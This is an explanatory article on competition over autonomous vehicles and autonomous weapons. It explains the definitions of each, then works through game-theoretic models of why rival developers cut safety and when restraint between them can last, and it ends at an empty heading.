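# Arms races in autonomous vehicles and military systems, and why coordination between rival developers is hard to sustain

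## What are autonomous vehicles and weapons, and when is competition over them an arms race?

An autonomous vehicle does the whole driving task itself, at least under stated conditions. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Companies such as Waymo and Tesla develop autonomous vehicles to sell rides and cars, while armed forces and their suppliers develop autonomous weapons to fight wars or deter them. Engineers in the two fields use much of the same technology and face a similar pressure, because a developer can often move faster by spending less on safety and may suspect that a rival is already doing so. The term "arms race" is commonly applied to all of this competition, but it accurately describes only some of it and is misleading for much of the rest.

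### Autonomous vehicles

Many new cars help their drivers without replacing them. The usual way to distinguish the two is a six-level scale of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 0, the car gives only warnings or momentary help, such as automatic emergency braking. At Level 1, it gives sustained help with either steering or speed, and at Level 2, with both at once. At Level 3, the system drives in certain conditions, such as a traffic jam, but a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4, no one has to take over, but the system drives only within a limited area or set of conditions. *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) gives the example of a local driverless taxi. At Level 5, the car can drive itself everywhere and in all conditions.

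The most important division is between Levels 2 and 3. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education handout, explains that you are driving up to Level 2, even with your feet off the pedals, but not from Level 3 upwards, even if you sit in the driver's seat. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* stresses that the levels describe features rather than whole cars, so a single car can have features at several levels.

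Brand names are a poor guide to whether a vehicle is autonomous. Tesla sells a feature called Full Self-Driving, but as Miller explains in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, a human driver has to supervise it constantly and be ready to take control at any moment. Tesla added the word "Supervised" to the name in early 2024. The need for supervision makes the feature driver assistance, whereas a Waymo taxi with nobody at the wheel is an autonomous vehicle.

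### Autonomous weapons

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In December 2025 the treaty's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) provisionally agreed on a definition. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) describes such a system as one or more weapons combined with technology that lets them find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". A system still counts if a human set the parameters of its targets beforehand, or if someone can use it without killing, for instance to destroy equipment.

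One drone is enough to show where the boundary falls. Picture a small aircraft with a camera and an explosive charge.

Under remote control, a pilot watches the video, picks out a truck and sends the drone into it, even if software flew the drone to the area. Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* gives a similar example and cites the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) view that the operator still makes the decision to attack when navigation is automatic, as long as the operator chooses the target and orders the strike.

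With assisted targeting, software marks possible vehicles on the pilot's screen. Once the pilot picks one, the drone follows it and flies the last stretch alone. The software does most of the finding and aiming, but a person still chooses the target. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), American policy classes such weapons, along with "fire and forget" weapons, as semi-autonomous, or "human in the loop".

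In autonomous engagement, a commander launches the drone towards an area with a stored profile of a military truck, and the drone strikes whatever matches, without anyone choosing the particular truck. As A News points out, the person who activates such a weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when, or where. The American term for this is "human out of the loop". If an operator can watch and call off the attack, the human is "on the loop", which American policy treats as a separate category. The CCW wording seems to cover on-the-loop weapons too, since the drone can finish the attack without the operator doing anything.

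The airframe, camera and charge could be identical in all three cases, which helps to explain why diplomats have argued over single words. In September 2026 the 128 states party to the convention agreed on a fuller, non-binding text, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. A United Nations transcript shows the chair telling delegates before the adoption that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was built for. The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets and a category. Officers who send a drone against a particular column of trucks they have identified have chosen the targets themselves, but a drone sent against military trucks in general selects its own targets and so falls within the definition.

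Autonomous weapons already exist by the CCW definition, although news coverage often places them in the near future. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) described the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza as still under remote human control, and relayed a warning from some experts that weapons able to choose their targets and kill were months away. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), by the international law professor Aurel Sari, describes the Harpy, an Israeli drone already in service. It circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, compares the signal with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars, and dives on a match. None of this requires machine learning. It was less clear in late 2026 how often armies let weapons choose among vehicles or people, because public information often does not show what part a human played in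 a given attack.

### What the two fields share

Pentagon programmes contributed a good deal to the development of self-driving cars. Miller traces this history from a 2001 defence budget in which Congress told the military to pursue unmanned ground vehicles. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted supply convoys that would not put soldiers at risk, and in 2004 it offered $1 million for a vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert by itself. The best entrant covered 7.4 miles. A year later five vehicles finished the new course. The winner, from Stanford University, combined data from laser scanners, radar and a camera into one picture of its surroundings. Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, later ran the self-driving project that Google started in 2009 and eventually turned into Waymo.

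The civilian industry got its sensors, navigation software and some of its engineers from a military programme. Later advances served both fields. After 2012, neural networks running on fast chips became good at recognising cars and pedestrians in camera images, and Tesla built its whole approach on that ability. Weapons can use a similar ability. The Israeli SPICE-250, Sari's other example, learns the features of a type of target before a strike and then looks for them with its optical seeker. The engineering problems differ after recognition, because a car has to avoid what it recognises on roads where most people are trying to cooperate, while a weapon has to hit its target despite an enemy who hides, jams and deceives.

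### Three kinds of competition

Waymo and Tesla are in a market race for passengers. Miller puts the world taxi and ride-hailing market at about $243 billion in 2023. The two companies use different technology. In 2019 a Waymo car might have carried more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computers, while Tesla's camera-only approach added perhaps $2,000 to the price of a car. The loser will lose money, perhaps all of it. But customers gain from better and cheaper rides, and both companies answer to the same American courts and regulators, who can order both to slow down.

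Governments, above all those of the United States and China, compete over the industries behind such products. They want the data, hardware, software and talent that AI depends on, and sometimes they try to deny these to each other. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) rejects the label "arms race" for this contest because only a minority of the capabilities that states pursue are entirely military, and because AI can make an economy more productive, while arms, once built, do not. The objection seems right for the economy as a whole, but it is weaker for the technologies that cars and weapons share, since a government that cuts off a rival's supply of chips may intend to hold back both.

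An arms race in the strict sense is a build-up in which each side arms largely in response to the other and faster than it otherwise would. The competitors are states and their armed forces, and they seek the ability to defeat or deter a particular opponent. No regulator oversees them, which is a large part of what separates them from Waymo and Tesla. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) explains that new arms promise one state more power relative to an adversary, so the adversary has to keep pace to maintain its position. A useful test is whether one side would keep buying if the other stopped. A general who buys drones because they cost less than crewed aircraft is modernising an army and would keep buying them, while one who buys them because a rival did might stop. Many armed forces are now buying autonomous systems quickly, but speed alone does not meet the definition.

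States can end up in an arms race without wanting one. Suppose a government stations autonomous drones along its border to stop an invasion. The drones could just as well lead an invasion, and the neighbouring state cannot be sure of the government's intentions, so it buys drones of its own. The first government then feels less safe than before. This is an example of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe and arm in turn. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) argues that competition over AI fits this pattern even if it is not an arms race, because nobody can easily predict how a rival will use a new technology. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the Cold War build-up in similar terms, as a dangerous situation that neither superpower desired. The security dilemma assumes that both sides mainly want to be safe, so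 it does not explain cases where one side intends to attack and the other is right to fear it.

### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides a precise way to describe the problem. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice, though the outcome need not be good for any of them.

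In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is an outcome that both sides dislike. The name comes from a story about two suspects, each of whom gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, includes a version in which a defence minister negotiates a limit on autonomous strike drones with a rival state. If both sides keep to the limit, they stay roughly equal and run less risk of accidental escalation. But the minister does best by accelerating while the rival holds back. If both accelerate, they pay for a dangerous arms race, and holding back alone is the worst outcome. In the table, 4 is the best result and 1 the worst, and our side's result comes first in each pair.

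| | Rival limits | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| We limit | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| We accelerate | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

We do better by accelerating whether the rival limits its drones (4 against 3) or accelerates too (2 against 1). The rival reasons the same way, so both sides accelerate and get 2, when they could have had 3 by limiting their drones. Even if they promise to do so, and each minister is certain that the other's engineers are competent and that the other government can and will do what it signed, each side still does better by breaking the promise. This holds when the two sides play the game only once and nobody can punish a breach afterwards.

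*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses a similar pressure as a formula. Each side's security equals its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is positive and measures the intensity of the rivalry. Safety work slows the growth of capability, so a side that pauses for safety falls behind if the other carries on, and in the Nash equilibrium both cut safety to the lowest level they can accept. This is a prisoner's dilemma only if racing together leaves both sides worse off than holding back together. If both gain the same amount of capability, each side's security changes by (1 − ψ) times that amount, which is an improvement when ψ is less than one. Racing together is therefore worse only if ψ is greater than one, or if one also counts the harm from accidents, which the formula leaves out.

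The stag hunt is more favorable to cooperation. Two hunters can bring down a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. *GT-HarmBench* matches this game to the adoption of safe practices. For example, two robotaxi companies might each be deciding whether to finish testing before launch. If both finish, the public trusts robotaxis and both companies get their best outcome. If only one rushes, it wins customers early, but its crashes damage the whole industry, including itself.

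| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| We are careful | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| We rush | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This game has two equilibria. If its rival is careful, a company does better by being careful too (4 against 3), so neither company has a reason to cheat on an agreement to finish testing. But if its rival rushes, a company does better by rushing too (2 against 1). The agreement can fail only if one company fears that the other will break it.

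How much fear it takes to break the agreement depends on the stakes. If we treat the numbers in the table as amounts, and *p* is the probability that the rival will be careful, then care brings 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and rushing brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so care is the better choice if *p* is above one half. If being the only careful one is a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1, care is the better choice only if *p* is above seven eighths, and a fairly small doubt about the rival is enough to break the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation puts accelerating ahead by exactly 1 at every value of *p*, so more trust in the rival does not reduce the advantage of accelerating.

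Which game a real contest resembles depends on whether each side would rather get ahead alone or hold back together. A government that thinks an unreliable weapon would endanger its own troops may prefer joint restraint, while one that expects a decisive advantage may prefer to get ahead. The minister's ranking in *GT-HarmBench* is part of a written scenario, not evidence of what actual ministers want. The two sides may also rank the outcomes differently. A government that prefers joint restraint will still race if its rival prefers to get ahead, because that rival will accelerate whatever the government does. With the numbers in the second table, it will also race if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to have that preference.

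## Why would rivals who all fear an accident still cut safety?

A developer that cuts its safety work keeps all the time it saves but bears only part of the added danger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this imbalance in *Racing to the precipice*, which was published in *AI & Society* in 2016. They were thinking of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but they offered the model for other technology races in which arriving first brings a large advantage. Later researchers have mostly extended or disputed it.

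### The basic model

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the technology first. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and going from complete safety to no precautions adds one point to its score. Only the winner uses its technology, which succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

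In the model, a team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster, no matter who caused it. If a rival wins and succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team loses when a rival wins instead. A team does not mind who wins when *e* = 0, and even when *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success only as bad as a disaster, so no team would rather have a disaster than lose.

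The variables translate fairly easily into the two fields, although the translation of "disaster" is a stretch in both.

| In the model | A robotaxi company | A drone programme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability *c* | Engineers, driving data, money | Engineers, factories, combat data |
| Safety *s* | Test driving before the human driver leaves, backup sensors, a gradual launch | Trials against decoys and jamming, a way to call off an attack |
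| Enmity *e* | Customers and investors lost if a rival launches first | Security lost if an adversary fields the weapon first |
| Range of capability μ | How far talent and data outweigh skipped tests in deciding who launches first | How far skill and industry outweigh skipped trials in deciding who fields the weapon first |
| Disaster | A crash so bad that the public rejects all robotaxis | A mistaken attack that starts a war neither side wanted |

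Suppose two teams have μ = 1.5 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable it is. This can happen because a team may know its staff and budget well and still have little idea how hard the problem is. If both teams choose complete safety, each wins half the time and gets an average payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 56% and its average payoff rises slightly, to 0.51. The careful team's average payoff falls to 0.44, and it now has a reason to cut safety as well.

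The teams stop cutting safety when both reach 0.75. Each still wins half the time, as it did when both were careful, but one race in four now ends in disaster and the average payoff has fallen to 0.375.

To see why they stop at 0.75, suppose that all *n* teams have chosen the same *s* and one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning gives it *s* on average and losing gives it *s*(1 − *e*), so winning is worth *se* more than losing, and the team gains ε*se*/μ. Against this, its technology is now more likely to fail by ε. That costs the team something only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so the cost is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

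*se*/μ = 1/*n*, and therefore *s* = μ/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*.

When μ is larger, the teams differ more in ability, so a skipped test is less likely to change who wins, and they skip fewer. When enmity, *e*, is lower, winning matters less. If *e* falls from 1 to 0.5 in the two-team race, the formula gives 1.5, so the teams choose complete safety and the risk disappears. Adding rivals makes each team less likely to be the one whose technology fails, while a small safety cut still adds just as much to its chance of winning. Each of five teams expects to win one race in five, so it counts only a fifth of the danger it adds. With μ = 1.5 and *e* = 1, all five choose a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%.

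### What rivals know about each other

Teams that learn more about their own ability take more risks in this model. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. In the two-team race with *e* = 1, this is simply half its capability. Even the strongest possible team, with a capability of 1.5, chooses 0.75, which is what every team chose in ignorance, and all weaker teams choose less. The average risk of disaster is

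1 − *n*μ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)]

as long as μ is less than *en* − *e* + 1. Above that point it is (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)μⁿ].

If every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap Δ between the best two matters. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second-best team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which gets it about *s* − Δ on average. If it stays behind, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The leader is secure only if overtaking is no better for the second team than staying behind, so the highest safety level it can safely choose is *s* = Δ/*e*. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the race has a 70% chance of ending in disaster. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] when μ is less than *e*. When μ is larger, the risk is that expression plus (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ].

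With μ = 1.5, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. Once teams know their own capabilities, revealing them slightly raises the risk between bitter rivals and slightly lowers it between milder ones. In the five-team race, information makes little difference because the risk is already so high. Adding teams can lower the risk when ability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own ability, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win against a larger field.

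The percentages come from chosen values of μ and *e*, not from measurements of any industry. The direction of each effect is more useful than its size, though some directions change under different assumptions.

### When luck matters

The highest score always wins in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, whereas in real engineering a weaker team sometimes gets lucky. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model and applied it to two states developing a dangerous military technology. They call the new variable decisiveness, *m*. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of winning against a rival is

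exp(*mk*₁)/[exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

When decisiveness (*m*) is 1, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins only 52% of the time. That rises to 73% at *m* = 10 and more than 99% at *m* = 50. A state has little reason to skip tests for a lead that barely improves its chances, so risk mostly rises with decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low while researchers are still searching for something that works and high when they are improving an existing design, which would make the late stages of a race more dangerous.

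Luck also changes the effect of revealing capabilities. Two states that compare their programmes may find that one is far ahead, which gives both less reason to cut safety, or that they are nearly level, which leads both to cut it. In a worked example with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Advice to publish everything, or to hide everything, is therefore hard to defend without some idea of how much a small lead improves the chance of winning.

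The paper illustrates the dangers of both with two episodes from 1957. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but he did not show them. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, by contrast, was public proof that the Soviet programme was good, and it started a race between two closely matched states. Both episodes fit the model, but they mainly show governments speeding up, with much less evidence that anyone cut safety to do it. The missile build-up also largely meant making more missiles, while the model is about inventing something new.

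### Who is behind

In the original model, when capabilities are public, a close race is the most dangerous kind because a leader with a small lead can take few precautions without falling behind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that the opposite can also happen. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time. At each step, a state can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning, but at a greater risk of a disaster that both sides would suffer.

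If the state that is behind has little chance of winning, or does not much mind losing, it waits, and the danger grows if it catches up. But if enmity is high and its technology is already fairly good, it gambles on the best version it has. Catching up would make this second state more careful, because better knowledge would let it get the same performance at less risk. A drone maker that is a year behind, with a weapon that works but has not been properly tested, would be in this position. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports experimental evidence that those who are behind take more risks.

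Helping the weaker side in an arms race may not always be wise, because it could turn a state that had given up into a reckless competitor. Stafford and colleagues are wary of general advice about the gap between rivals and suggest reducing enmity instead, which never increases the danger in their model.

Their other result is that safety research can backfire. Suppose that a powerful weapon has a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, and a weaker one has a 5% chance. Both sides think 20% is too much and use the weaker weapon. Engineers then reduce the powerful weapon's risk to 12%, both sides accept that and switch to it, and the risk from each deployment rises from 5% to 12%. These figures are invented to illustrate the paper's mechanism, which is called risk compensation. It matters most when states are still holding back from using their most dangerous technology.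 If bitter enemies already use theirs, any improvement in its safety lowers the risk of a disaster.

A government that keeps a human in control of autonomous weapons because it fears killing civilians or escalating a crisis may give up that control once the weapons seem safe enough, even though substantial risks remain.

### The least careful rival

Cautious governments and companies may not be able to make up for less cautious rivals. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who each choose how tightly to restrict their own version of a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everybody. The danger therefore depends only on the loosest restrictions anyone has chosen.

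A player that is stricter than its least careful rival can loosen its restrictions a little and compete better without adding to the danger, because that rival's restrictions already determine how great the danger is. It keeps loosening until it matches the rival. In equilibrium all players have the same restrictions, however differently they feel about risk, so a cautious army runs the same risks as a reckless one. The player most eager to win determines how loose those restrictions can be.

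Rivals can have reason to cut safety even when the prize is small compared with the harm they risk. In one case Polborn considers, the benefit of winning is only a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe. The formula gives a 7% risk of catastrophe when a player 10% stronger than its sole rival wins 57% of the time, and about 42% when that player wins 95% of the time. These are the risks in the best equilibria. There is always another equilibrium in which everyone drops all restrictions, because no player can reduce the danger alone.

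Polborn also disagrees with the original model about the effect of adding rivals. With five players instead of two, the 7% falls to about 4% and the 42% to 32%, so a contest between two is the worst case. In the original model, a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, which it is unlikely to do in a large field. Polborn's players can cause the catastrophe whether they win or not, so adding rivals does not reduce their fear of causing it, but does make a small advantage less likely to win the prize.

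Polborn's version seems closer to the robotaxi business, where a bad crash by any company, even one that was never going to lead the market, could damage every company's reputation. But the calculation holds the most reckless player's preferences fixed as others join. In practice, each new entrant might be more reckless than all the rest, and this risk could easily outweigh the benefit of a larger field.

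Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, agrees with the original model on this point. Gan studies AI laboratories that decide how much computing power to put into getting ahead, and finds that each races harder when there are more of them, because each bears a smaller share of the danger. This result assumes that the total danger at a given level of effort does not depend on the number of laboratories.

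Gan mainly tries to separate two reasons why laboratories go too fast. They want the prize, and each ignores the harm its speed does to others. In an example with three laboratories, racing takes them through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, the period would last 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. The prize accounts for roughly two thirds of the difference if one averages over the order in which the two causes are removed. That share depends on an assumption rather than a measurement, because Gan chooses the strength of the contest to make the laboratories race at the assumed speed. The example is more persuasive about how much one careful laboratory can achieve. If it alone slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and most of the danger remains.

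Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the common pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, because none could then get ahead. This is consistent with the earlier results about openness, since a drone maker may panic when it learns how good its rival's drone is, but receiving the design lets it catch up. Armies are unlikely to hand over their designs, and Gan notes that even AI laboratories publish late and keep some research private.

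### Does anyone win the whole race?

The assumption of a single winner fits cars poorly, because several robotaxi companies can share a city, even if one arrives later. Enmity is probably well below 1 for a company with enough money to wait, but it may be close to 1 for a start-up whose investors will leave if a rival launches first.

Most weapons races are not winner-take-all. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that states developing the next fighter jet or tank are unlikely to cut many corners, even against a bitter rival, because the loser ends up only slightly worse off than the winner. Many autonomous weapons look like improvements of this kind. For example, an army can still field a drone swarm a year after its enemy does. The pressure to cut safety would be stronger for a weapon that could disable an opponent's defences before the opponent could respond, or during a war, when a delay of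 months may mean losing lives and territory.

The problem remains even when the winner doesn't take everything. Polborn's results also hold when players compete for shares of a market. If the losers use their technology too, they can cause accidents. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this raises the risk, partly because each side's precautions then protect it less, and partly because the losers tend to be less careful than the winner.

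### Does an accident hurt everyone?

Most car crashes injure a few people and cost one company money, unlike the shared disaster in these models. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models a race closer to this. Safe developers pay extra and move more slowly. Unsafe ones may lose everything in an accident, without any loss to their careful rivals. Developers earn income during the race, and customers may leave an unsafe one if they find out it has been cutting safety.

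Companies can still end up less safe than they would like. Suppose that skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast and the final prize is much larger than the income along the way. If the chance of an accident is above 78%, safe behaviour spreads on its own. If it is below 33%, the developers do better as a group by taking the risk. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off being safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway, so regulation could help. When the income along the way matters more than the prize, developers may instead be more cautious than is good for them as a group. For example, a robotaxi company that earns steady fares has more to lose from carelessness than one that depends entirely on a launch.

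These thresholds count only the developers' own gains and losses, not the harm to others, such as pedestrians. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when the harm falls on third parties or is hard to trace to its source. Courts can partly correct this by making the manufacturer pay for the harm. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) models a manufacturer that weighs road safety against production costs while human drivers adjust to its cars. It finds that well-designed liability rules improve the manufacturer's choice and discourage the human drivers from becoming careless. Only the crash record can show whether companies have in fact been careful.

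With weapons, who gets hurt depends on the accident. A drone that attacks its own side's troops mainly hurts the army that launched it, while a mistaken strike that starts a war hurts both sides. Civilians may suffer in either case without having any say in the race. Stafford and colleagues tried a version of their model in which a disaster harms only the state responsible. Their main results still held, because wanting to win is enough to make states take risks they would otherwise avoid.

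Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of a shared disaster would not stop a race, however terrible the disaster. Suppose each side expects that if it does not deploy a dangerous technology first, the other will. The disaster then does a side the same harm whether it deploys or waits, so its choice depends on the prize and not on the size of the disaster. Tan names autonomous weapons as a plausible example.

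In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They consider two states that can either race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or pause. If the states think a disaster would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they think it would be somewhat less bad, each wants to pause only if the other does, as in the stag hunt. In other cases, the leader pauses and the state behind it races, much like the frustrated laggard described by Stafford and colleagues.

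The two papers differ mainly on whether one side's restraint makes a disaster less likely. Tan assumes that if one side holds back, the rival will go ahead anyway and the danger will be the same. This seems wrong for most autonomous weapons, since an army that tests its drones properly prevents some accidents no matter what the enemy does. Fear of accidents should therefore make armies somewhat more careful, though less than if they had no rivals.

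### Do rivals choose only once?

Each team in the original model picks a safety level once, and the race ends before anyone can respond. In practice, a robotaxi company chooses again with every software release and every new city, and an army does so with every batch of drones. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, observe that questions of monitoring and coordination over time cannot arise in a model with a single choice. Rivals who can see each other's past choices may be able to reward restraint or punish a breach, and so maintain safety where one-shot models predict they will cut it.

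## Can rivals who watch each other hold back together?

A government that secretly breaks a limit on drones keeps its advantage only until its rival finds out and starts building too. If it would lose more after that than it gained before, it has a reason to keep to the limit even though nobody can force it to. Restraint can therefore last when the two sides face the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly.

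### Repeating the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose that in each period a government gets *R* if both sides hold back, *P* if both race, and *T* (for temptation) if it races while its rival holds back, with *T* > *R* > *P*. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value of a payoff next period compared with the same payoff now. It is low for a government that is impatient or expects the contest to end soon. Each side holds back until it discovers a breach, and then races forever. Discovering a breach takes *L* periods, which is called the detection lag.

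A government that keeps the agreement gets *R* in every period, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ). A government that breaks it gets *T* for *L* periods and *P* from then on, a total of [*T*(1 − δᴸ) + *P*δᴸ]/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

δᴸ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is one half. If δ = 0.9, the agreement survives a lag of six periods but not seven, because 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. With a more patient government (δ = 0.95), it survives a lag of up to 13 periods. If δ is 0.9 but the temptation *T* rises from 5 to 9, it survives a lag of only two periods.

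These lags are probably too long for weapons, because the formula leaves out any lasting benefit from a cheater's head start. If the hidden work puts the cheater permanently ahead, so that it gets 2 in each period of open racing instead of 1, the longest tolerable lag falls from six periods to three. If it gets 3 or more per period, it gains by cheating even if the rival finds out after one period, because getting caught is no worse than keeping the agreement.

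A threat to race forever is also risky if either side can wrongly believe the other has broken the agreement. With the original numbers, an agreement that never fails is worth 30 in total and permanent racing is worth 10. If there is a 5% chance in each period that a false alarm sets off the race, the agreement is worth only about 24. Governments could instead copy the rival's last move, a rule known as tit for tat. Under this rule, rivals may return to restraint after a mistake, but the punishment for cheating is less severe.

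Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two governments that each expect the other to race will both race, no matter how patient they are or how quickly they would detect a breach. Restraint also breaks down if both know when the contest will end. Neither can punish a breach in the last period, so both race then. That removes the reason to hold back in the period before, and so on back to the start.

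### Keeping pace with safety work

The formula treats every period alike, but a technology builds on itself and may become more dangerous as it advances. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes both features in a model of two AI firms. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had called in September 2026 for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh asked when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

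Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*, between 0 and 1, which neither firm controls. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge supports. Once it goes further, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at any time, and the risk may rise as the firm gets further ahead of safety knowledge. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*.

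A firm with capability *A*₁ facing a rival with capability *A*₂ earns exp(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂), so its own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, which means that both firms profit when both advance. If they race together instead of pacing together, each firm's capability grows faster by 1 − *g* and its profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). In exchange, they accept the risk of disaster. Pacing together therefore pays at least as much as racing together when

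effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The hazard is the risk of disaster per unit of time. Because the real hazard may rise during a race, the formula uses the constant hazard that would make racing as attractive as the real one does.

If the firms see each other's progress immediately, this condition is enough to make pacing an equilibrium, because a firm that speeds up gains no time alone in the lead. The same is true in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when the detection lag is zero, where restraint requires only that *R* be at least as large as *P*.

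At a higher hazard, above (1 − *g*)α, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. A firm that is ahead would slow down even if its rival never did, because it would gain more from the lower risk than it would lose by letting the rival catch up. Only the leading firm can lower the risk by slowing down, since the danger depends on the most advanced technology.

The table shows the results of these formulas for α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, assuming the hazard is constant whenever a firm is beyond the safety level. Payoffs are per unit of current profit.

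| Hazard | Payoff if both pace | Payoff if both race | What can last when progress is visible | Longest lag that pacing survives when progress is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.42 | Racing | None |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.38 | Racing or pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing | Any |

In the two middle rows, both firms would rather slow down together, but each does best to race if its rival always races. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one firm is slightly ahead. The leader's payoff is 0.345 if it races at once. If it slows down and the rival catches up and keeps racing, the leader gets 0.340. If the rival also slows down after catching up, their formulas put the leader's payoff at about 0.370. By slowing down, the leader risks losing 0.005 to gain about 0.025, which is worthwhile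 if it sees more than about a one in six chance that the rival will do the same.

Firms can also wait too long to hold back. If capability is already far beyond what safety knowledge supports, the leader races forever, because pausing would mean giving up growth for a long time while its existing technology stays dangerous. Faster safety research helps because it shortens the wait and lets pacing firms advance more quickly. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example lowers the hazard needed for pacing from 0.5 to 0.1. Stafford and colleagues found that safety research could backfire by tempting states to use more dangerous technology. The two results are compatible because safety research in Fudenberg and Koh's model raises the level that firms can reach without any danger, whereas the states in Stafford's model accept some danger throughout.

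### Progress that rivals cannot see

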